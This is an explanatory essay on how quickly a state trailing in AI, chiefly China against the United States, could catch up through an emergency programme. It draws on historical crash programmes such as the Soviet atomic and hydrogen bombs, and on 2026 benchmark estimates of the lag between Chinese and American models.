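# How quickly a rival state could catch up in AI after an emergency mobilisation

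## What catching up means and what an estimate needs

A state that falls behind a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) may respond with an emergency programme, a state-directed effort that overrides normal budgets, markets and rules to advance AI quickly. Its government could pool the country's computing power, spend without waiting for the next budget, draft researchers into a single project, and copy or steal from the rival. Judging such a programme requires working out what it can change and by when.

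The idea already has official backing in the US, the country that is ahead. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite the recommendation as an example of the thinking they oppose.

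The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI systems, and the follower is the state trying to catch up. The frontier consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given date, including those that developers have held back from release. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap "may in fact be widening", since American companies have many models that the public has never seen.

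### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. In training, developers run text, images and other data through the network and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. Besides data, they need compute, the computing power for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. They also need good algorithms, the methods that determine how much a network learns from a given amount of compute, and researchers who can make all of this work together. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Improvements increasingly come after the initial training, from training the model further and letting it compute for longer before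 it answers.

All that spending produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then download the model, known as an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reported to the same congressional commission in March 2026 that most Chinese developers publish their weights. That may be changing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published two months later by an American developer with a commercial stake in the rivalry, observed that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves.

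People disagree about how far good algorithms can make up for missing compute, which matters greatly to a follower short of chips. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, described Chinese companies coping with scarce chips through efficient designs, such as networks that activate only some of their parts for each piece of text. The think tank Brookings credits the Chinese developer DeepSeek with nearly matching OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning in this way, probably with far less compute. Anthropic argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, so the side with more chips should pull ahead in algorithms too. These positions are partly compatible, because efficient design can keep a follower close to existing methods even if the side with more chips discovers new ones first.

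### Four finish lines

"Catching up" can mean at least four things:

1. Matching a model the leader already has. For example, the follower trains a system that writes software as well as the one the leader's best developer finished last winter.
2. Matching a leader that keeps moving. For example, the follower's newest model is as good as the leader's newest model on the same day.
3. Matching the scale at which the leader can run its systems. For example, both states have equally good models, and the follower can keep as many copies at work as the leader can.
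4. Reaching a level of military or economic use before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. For example, the follower uses AI to find and repair the flaws in its power grid's software before the leader can exploit them.

Anthropic fairly objects to describing the rivalry as a race, because that suggests a line after which one side has won for good. But a government planning a programme still needs a target, and these four targets require different resources and different amounts of time.

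Suppose that in July the follower completes a model as good as one the leader had in January. The follower's lag, the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability, is six months. The lag is a reasonable guide to when the follower will match the leader's existing models. If both sides keep up their present pace, the follower will match the leader's July model by the following January.

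Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It can be much longer than the lag, because a follower advances partly through its own research, done without help from the leader's work, and partly through diffusion, the flow of knowledge and capability from leader to follower by open or illicit routes. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it draws near, and it has to cover the remaining distance mostly alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two AI powers, uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. Both numbers are judgments that Gan took from a published scenario, so they illustrate the difference but don't establish its size.

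A follower that is six months behind a moving leader may never catch up. It could match each of the leader's old models and still be six months behind five years later. To draw level, it has to advance faster than the leader and keep doing so until the gap closes. The amount of progress a lag represents also depends on how fast the leader is advancing. In Gan's scenario, the leader starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three, so a three-month lag is a small gap at the start but amounts to half of the total progress by the end.

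A test score measures a model's quality but not how many copies its owner can run, so scale has to be estimated separately. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute at RAND, an American research organisation, expected Chinese models to match American ones in quality while the United States kept more advanced chips and far more of them. He thought the chips mattered more. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or related services to another country. A follower in that position might trail by six months on tests but be able to do only about a tenth of the work. The time it needs to close the gap in scale depends on chip supply and can't be inferred from the six-month gap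 in test scores.

Under the remaining definition, the follower must catch up before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, and nobody knows when that would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term, decisive strategic advantage, for a superiority large enough to permit "complete world domination". Sytsma (2026) defines an economic counterpart in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A leader has it when better AI, wider use of AI and new investment reinforce one another so strongly that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. Sytsma separately models the gaps in the quality of each side's AI, the extent of its use and the hardware available to run it. In the simulations, some early leads fade as technology spreads and capital adjusts, while others, even modest ones, grow into dominance. The model assumes AI that can replace human labour completely,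 so its results apply to more advanced AI than exists today.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that arriving first would be enough. A decisive advantage may require a large lead, say capability level 30 against a rival's 15, and a rival only slightly behind might be safe. They also cite research that ties military strength mainly to the number of important weapons a state has, and AI may not speed up factories soon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and could fail. If they are right, a follower six months behind may still have years to catch up. But Anthropic expects a state to field some new capabilities, such as automated discovery of software flaws, within weeks, and for these a six-month delay could be too long. The deadline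 probably differs by use, which is a reason to name the use before estimating the time.

### The quantities

An estimate needs six quantities: the present lag, the recognition delay, mobilisable compute, new chip supply, diffusion, and the leader's speed.

An estimate starts from the present lag, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, puts at an average of seven months for Chinese models, within a range of four to 14. These figures exclude unreleased systems, which also lengthen the recognition delay, the time between a state falling behind and its government deciding to act. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI firms, rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after a deployment lag, and the longer that lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds. Governments have a similar difficulty. According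 to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, the state of the competition rarely becomes visible until an event exposes it, as the release of DeepSeek's R1 model did in January 2025, when the American lead proved surprisingly narrow. The recognition delay does not simply add to the lag, because the follower's companies keep working in the meantime. The follower loses the extra speed that an emergency programme would have provided during those months.

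Mobilisable compute is the part of a country's existing stock that its government could bring together in one project. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI forecasts, estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China as a whole had about 15 per cent, and a national effort brought together 10 per cent of the world total. Those shares are old, but the arithmetic still holds, and pooling existing chips could give the largest Chinese project perhaps ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. A government can do this only once, and further growth depends on new chip supply, meaning the chips that the follower can make, buy or smuggle once the emergency has begun. New chip supply is likely to matter most for matching the leader's scale.

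Diffusion includes published research, open-weight models and illicit routes such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and theft of model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing weights. A successful theft could bring the follower level with an existing model overnight, provided it has people skilled enough to run and improve that model. But the follower would gain no chips, and the stolen model would start to become outdated as soon as the leader finished its next one.

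How quickly it ages depends on the leader's speed, which is the hardest of the six to forecast. The leader may slow down, by choice or under an agreement, which is the case Gan studies. It may also speed up through automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If that research goes faster with better models and more compute, the leader's present advantage in both would widen the gap, and a programme sized to the leader's current pace would fall short.

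### Why China and the United States

Most of the evidence concerns China's attempt to catch up with the United States. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-resourced, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier, and American export controls have made it unusually easy to study how a shortage of chips affects a country that is behind. But Beijing may not have the same goal as the American labs. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Anthropic notes that Beijing prioritises using AI across the economy and the state. A Chinese emergency programme might therefore concentrate on using AI, and its planners could consider it a success even if China never had the best model.

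The United States could also be the one catching up. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by Futurism, reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. On Epoch AI's measure the Chinese lag never fell below four months, so whether the lead has changed hands depends on the test. Still, a Chinese lead is plausible enough that CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. An American emergency programme would have plenty of chips, but they would be scattered among competing companies, so its main difficulty would be pooling them. It could also download much of what it needed to study, as long as Chinese developers kept publishing their models' weights.

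## What past crash programmes achieved

Governments have previously launched emergency programmes to close a technological gap. One put a satellite into orbit within months, while another has built an industry that still trails after twelve years. The times in the table run from the government's decision to the first success.

| Programme | Trigger | Decision | Result | Time taken | Outside help | Main bottleneck |
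|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Hiroshima, August 1945 | August 1945 | Test in August 1949 | 4 years | Stolen US design; German specialists and uranium | Uranium |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | US decision to pursue one, January 1950 | February 1950 | Limited version in August 1953, full version in November 1955 | 3.5 years and nearly 6 years | Early US ideas from a spy; evidence from US tests | Finding a design that worked |
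| Chinese atomic bomb | US nuclear threats in the 1950s | January 1955 | Test in October 1964 | Nearly 10 years | Soviet training and equipment until 1960 | Enriched uranium |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | US and Soviet hydrogen bombs | About 1960 | Test in June 1967 | 6 to 7 years | Little known | Finding a design that worked |
| First US satellite | Sputnik, October 1957 | November 1957 | Launch in January 1958 | Under 3 months | None | None for a small satellite |
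| Soviet copies of IBM computers | IBM's System/360, 1964 | 1967 | First machines in the early 1970s, still behind IBM | About 5 years | Western machines, manuals and software | Components and manufacturing |
| Chinese state chip funds | Dependence on imported chips | 2014 | Large industry, still behind in advanced chips | 12 years so far | Imported machines, foreign-trained engineers | Advanced chipmaking machines |

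### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union already had good physicists and a small bomb research project when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Two of the physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a spy delivered a British report that a bomb was feasible, but the government did nothing. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved the research project about a year later and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. By early 1945 it employed perhaps 1,000 people.

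Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the Soviet atomic bomb project an emergency programme. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) made Beria head of a special committee with its own account at the State Bank. A new directorate would run the laboratories and plants, and outside organisations needed special permission to interfere with its work or ask about it. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the directorate should take over. Beria also took charge of all foreign intelligence work on uranium and atomic bombs. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

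About half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it, because the uranium supply determined how fast the project could move. The historian Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust controlled from Washington held 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the Americans had ore with 50 per cent or more, according to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Its prospectors found large deposits in occupied East Germany the following year. Two Soviet physicists had already found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor.

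The Soviet Union also had a detailed description of the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed, passed it on in June 1945. The USSR Council of Ministers' resolution *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) called on Soviet designers to build equivalents of the two American bomb types. Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, chose to copy the plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly.

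Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme are imprecise. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified American records of the Soviet test, puts the saving at a year or two, citing Holloway. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's view as months or even years. Kurchatov wrote that the stolen material let his researchers skip many laborious stages. Khariton's team still had to verify everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a review of Holloway's history of the programme in The New York Review of Books.

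The dates suggest a limit to how much the stolen plans could speed up the Soviet programme. Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one, and the Soviet bomb test came four years and six weeks after the American test. Even though they already had the design, the Soviets took about 32 months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, compared with about 31 for the Americans. The plans probably still helped by compensating for a ruined industry.

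Gordin points out that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States did in the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme, which took about three and a half years. The Soviet programme looked late to leaders in Moscow because Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947. Problems with plutonium production and enrichment delayed the bomb, even though Stalin had told him to spare no expense and prisoners worked in the mines and on the reactor site.

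### Hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, which can release far more energy than an atomic bomb. The United States tested its first full design, Mike, in November 1952. The Soviet programme was well under way by then. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* dates its acceleration to February 1950, when the Soviet government responded to President Truman's order to continue American work on the weapon.

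The Soviets were nine months behind the Americans on the hydrogen bomb if the goal was a powerful, usable weapon, and three years behind if it was the design that mattered in the long run. In August 1953, nine months after the American Mike test, they tested a bomb that released the energy of 400 kilotons of TNT, about 20 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. American experts have tended to dismiss it as not a true hydrogen bomb because its design, unlike Mike's, could not be scaled up almost without limit. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, object that an aircraft could carry it, whereas Mike weighed some 80 tons and was never meant as a weapon. The Soviets tested a bomb on the same principle as Mike in November 1955.

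Central direction accounted for some of that time, because an emergency programme can commit a country's best people to a mistake. In November 1953 the government ordered a larger version of the bomb it had just tested, after the physicist Andrei Sakharov had too hastily promised one. His colleagues soon considered it a poor prospect, but Goncharov writes that the order stayed in force and drew theorists away from better ideas until July 1955.

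The Soviet breakthrough on the hydrogen bomb came after the American Bravo test of March 1954. The explosion was so powerful that Soviet scientists concluded an efficient design must exist. They had just abandoned one approach and knew the limits of another, so the remaining option was a two-stage bomb. Within weeks they worked out that radiation from an atomic explosion could compress the fusion fuel. They tested a bomb based on this idea about 20 months later, roughly the time the Americans had needed after their own breakthrough in spring 1951.

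Whether the Soviets had more help than this is still in dispute. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from Mike may have revealed the strong compression central to the American design. British scientists did learn the principle from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which shows that the method could work but not that Soviet scientists used it. Fuchs had also passed on an early scheme that involved compression by radiation. Goncharov finds that Soviet theorists kept it as a backup and never analysed it. They had a valuable clue for years without recognising it, which is a reason not to count everything a follower steals as progress.

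China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967. The same step took the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union more than six. China's lag behind the United States fell from 19 years for the atomic bomb to under 15 for the hydrogen bomb. The comparison slightly overstates China's speed, because its theorists began work on the hydrogen bomb before the atomic bomb was ready. The atomic bomb had taken China nearly ten years, partly because the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists in 1960 and left Chinese engineers to finish the plants alone.

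### A satellite in under four months

The United States put its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It could respond this quickly because the rocket already existed. The US Army had flown a version of it in 1956, so the emergency decision was mostly to let the Army go ahead. The government had previously given the satellite project to a separate rocket, Vanguard, which exploded at launch in December 1957.

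The quick launch of Explorer 1 closed only a small part of the gap with the Soviet Union. The satellite weighed about 14 kilograms, compared with about 84 for Sputnik, and the Soviet Union still had more powerful rockets. In April 1961 it sent the first person into orbit, ten months before the United States did so. Idle capacity had let the United States respond quickly, but matching Soviet lifting power required new rockets and several more years.

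### Copying a product that keeps improving

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers compatible with the System/360, which IBM had announced three years earlier. It chose compatibility so that the machines could run the large stock of software written for IBM's. But Soviet engineers had to work out how the IBM machines functioned, redesign them around Soviet components and prepare factories to build them. When the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the next generation, the System/370, which the Soviet Union and its allies then began to copy.

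If the leader introduces a new generation every four years and the follower needs eight years to copy one, the follower's newest machine will always be two generations behind, however many it produces. Extra money reduces the lag only if it makes copying faster. To catch up, the follower has to design something better itself, but the Soviet decision had moved engineers from original design to copying.

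China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and added further rounds in 2019 and 2024, the last worth 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Chinese factories can now make chips that they could not make in 2014. But foreign manufacturers have improved too, and the most advanced production depends on machines that Chinese companies have struggled to replace. In 2022 investigators detained or questioned several people connected with the fund over suspected corruption. It is hard to tell how much the money would have achieved without foreign export controls, so the funds are better evidence of how long it takes to develop a chip industry than of whether subsidies work.

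### How well the leader predicted the date

Most American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were too late. In the autumn of 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates ranging from five to 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, or 1951. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and how hard the plants had been to build, and he did not expect Stalin to force a devastated economy to build them anyway.

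The CIA's forecasts became worse with time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director sent the president an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953, about five years away, as the most probable. The Soviets tested a bomb less than 14 months later. Analysts repeated the estimate five days before the test and, as Burr found, again three weeks after it, because they had not yet heard about it.

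The analysts' main mistake was to misjudge the bottleneck, the Soviet supply of uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys and assumed that restrictions on equipment exports were working. According to Steury, they discounted evidence that a chemical plant in East Germany was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was in making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts also made no allowance for espionage or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

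One of the analysts' calculations, made in June 1947, came close to the actual date of the first Soviet bomb. They assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the stage of the first American reactor and would now advance at the American pace, which gave a date of January 1950. The Soviet reactor had started about five months earlier than they assumed, and the bomb arrived about five months earlier than they calculated. American experience was therefore a good guide to the Soviet schedule from the first reactor onwards, although Steury argues that it was a poor one. The analysts went wrong when they added years for a uranium shortage that the Soviets were already overcoming.

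Vague questions made the forecasts harder to judge. Gordin observes that "five years" could refer to a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and that people kept saying five years as the years passed. The CIA's director later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but the first Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date the agency had given and nearly four years before the date it had considered most probable. The Americans did better in 1964, when they publicly predicted China's first test a few weeks before it happened. By then they had satellite photographs of the test site, which have no close equivalent for a training run inside a data centre.

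### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied an American design from 1945, and it ended the American monopoly even though the Americans had since improved their designs. A copy of a four-year-old AI model would be worth much less against an opponent with current ones. The bomb is therefore a fair precedent for a follower that needs one particular capability, such as a system that can find flaws in software. A follower that wants to match the leader's newest model every year is in a position more like that of the Soviet computer industry.

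The famous cases also make emergency programmes look more reliable than they are, because people remember the ones that worked. Libya bought equipment and bomb designs from a Pakistani smuggling network but gave up its programme in 2003 without having built a weapon. Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union had physicists who could use what its spies sent, and thinks they could have built a bomb without that intelligence, though more slowly. Libya lacked such physicists, and the designs it bought did not make up for that.

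Knowing that something is possible should help in AI as it did with bombs. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern imagines that the United States demonstrates AGI, after which China's leader declares a national emergency and China catches up in about a year. The one-year figure is an assumption in an argument about what the leading country would do with its advantage. The Soviet precedents support the idea of a rapid mobilisation, since Hiroshima turned a laboratory project into a national priority within two weeks, but they give less support to catching up in a year. The Soviets still needed four years after Hiroshima, and 20 months after the American Bravo test, when most of the industry was already in place.

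The fastest programmes already had the parts that take longest to develop when the emergency began. The Americans had a rocket in 1957, and the Soviets had bomb plants and an experienced team in 1954. Where a physical input was missing, progress depended on whether the state could obtain it by effort alone. The Soviets put hundreds of thousands of people to work looking for uranium and found that it was fairly common. Making advanced chips takes specialised machines and years of accumulated skill, so a government can't expect to solve a chip shortage the same way. A follower that already has enough chips, spread across its companies, is in a position more like the American one in 1957.

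## Measuring how far behind a rival is

Evaluators have to convert AI models' test scores into a lag in months. Their 2026 estimates for Chinese models ranged from three to ten months, sometimes for the same model. Most of that spread comes from which tests they chose and how strictly they defined a match.

### From scores to months

The usual method is to match dates:

1. Give the same tests to models from both countries and combine each model's results into one score.
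2. Note the score of the follower's best model.
3. Find the date on which one of the leader's models first reached that score.
4. Count the months since then.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests, provides a worked example. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60. In Epoch AI's table, the best American model in late summer 2025 was GPT-5, with 150.00. American models passed Kimi's score on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out.

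The best American model in April was GPT-5.4 Pro, about six points ahead of Kimi. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap in scores widened to nearly eight points. The lag in months stayed the same, because the new model did not change when the Americans first passed 151.60. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Without a stronger Chinese model, it would have reached six months by 18 May. A reading taken just after a Chinese release therefore makes China look closer than one taken just before.

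Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by months. GLM-5.1, from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6 and scored 149.94. That is just under GPT-5's 150.00, so the matching date is August 2025 and the lag is eight months. The 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models on the index changes the lag by three months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points, so any lag based on one model is a rough estimate.

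Epoch addresses both problems in its comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private. It calculates the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the results. To allow for errors in the scores, it resamples the test results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag by this rule is four months. It rises to six if the open-weight model's central score has to be higher. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the leader had the same capability, because the 5 per cent rule can count a model as having caught up even when most recalculations put it behind.

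Epoch compares open models with closed ones, but its results also work fairly well as a comparison between China and the United States. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference to the results after July 2024.

These methods can measure a gap only after the rival has closed it. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Nobody could have measured that gap when o1-preview came out. For the same reason, nobody can yet measure how long Chinese developers will need to match the newest American models.

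### The readings from 2026

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government. It uses item response theory, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests and put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

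On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in the spring and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If the Chinese model solves a task half the time, this gap implies that the American model solves it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of those results, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference between its findings and DeepSeek's. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro evidently did better on the tests DeepSeek chose to report.

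Evaluations of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, show how much the estimated lag depends on the tests used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, on the widely used Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis.

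*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives two more estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 is, both for hacking skills only. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. AISI also asked models to attack simulated company networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may either lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long plan. Still, the longer test is closer to what a state would want such a system to do.

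Public tests also make the lag look shorter than private ones do. *How far behind are open models* finds that open-weight models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are mostly secret. The most likely explanation is that developers train towards public tests, either deliberately or by letting the questions slip into the training data.

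Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so by its estimate China has gained ground. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose only from three months (for the period up to October 2025) to four. CAISI's figure fell from eight months to six between its two reports, but two models released eight weeks apart are not enough to establish a trend.

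The autumn readings are harder to compare. In October Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reported that, on a version of the ECI covering only cyber skills, GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, wrongly presented this as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also suggested that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. But in October Mint had reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, the smallest gap so far.

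| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five subjects | Date matching, some private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight and closed models | Date matching on the ECI, daily average | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring | Open-weight and closed models, 17 tests | Dates on which each side passed set scores | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
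| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Date matching on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 and US models, several subjects | Date matching, some private tests | About 6 months |
| AISI | July | Two Chinese models and closed models, cyber only | Date matching | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | Date matching on the cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |
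| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and an Anthropic model | Difference in scores on LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| Tom's Hardware | November | Chinese and Western models in general | Projection | Up to 9 months |

### How a 3 per cent gap can coexist with a nine-month lag

The nine-month lag in Tom's Hardware is a projection. It starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and rests on the assumption that the lag will grow because Chinese developers have less access to rented chips and American developers are making distillation harder. The article gives no calculation for the nine months. So the two headlines partly describe different things, a difference in scores in October and a lag that might develop later.

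A model with a measured lag of eight months can still score within 3 percentage points of a leading model on some tests. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it solved 97 per cent of the problems in a high-school mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. The mathematics test is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every problem, so it can no longer show how far apart they are.

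Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, which ranks models on a mixture of tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires the date on which an American model first scored 81.1. If top scores had been rising by two points a month, the lag would be about five weeks, but at two points every eight months it would be more than eight months. The percentage gap also depends on how many easy questions the test contains, since questions that both models answer correctly raise both scores and shrink the relative gap.

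The series is still somewhat informative because Bloomberg Intelligence has repeated the measurement. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June, then fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. Chinese models have clearly improved on LiveBench, but it is less clear how much of that improvement extends to other work. Only three of the 15 models in the October ranking were Chinese.

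The choice of tasks can even reverse which country appears to be ahead, so a ranking on one kind of task can't stand for general ability. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. The result came from Arena, which ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The American and British government institutes then tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which models turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The Decoder reported the result under the title *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American institute, warned that its score for the model was less certain than others because it came from this single test of 41 tasks.

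An index can also change between two readings. In November the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent. Artificial Analysis had recently revised the index, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Anthropic had also released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. The 28 per cent and Bloomberg's 3 per cent come from different tests and different models, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that China fell far behind within two months. It is safer to rescore all the old models on the new version of an index before comparing dates, as yaroslavvb did in June.

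### Errors that shorten or lengthen the lag

Nearly all these lags leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month average because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's personal estimate.

Chinese developers also hold some models back, so a comparison that covers only open-weight models can miss their best work. This seems to have mattered little so far. Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026 without publishing its weights, and it scored 149.08 on the ECI, compared with 148.22 for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January. Both scores are below GPT-5's, so both models match the same period of American progress. The error will grow if Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their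 strongest models or start keeping those models secret.

Distillation may raise a follower's test scores more than its general ability. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench. A model could learn to imitate good answers to familiar kinds of question without acquiring the skill needed for unfamiliar ones. The gap between public and private test scores is consistent with this explanation, but developers practising on the public tests would produce much the same gap. Whatever the cause, public test scores understate the lag, and private tests correct part of the error.

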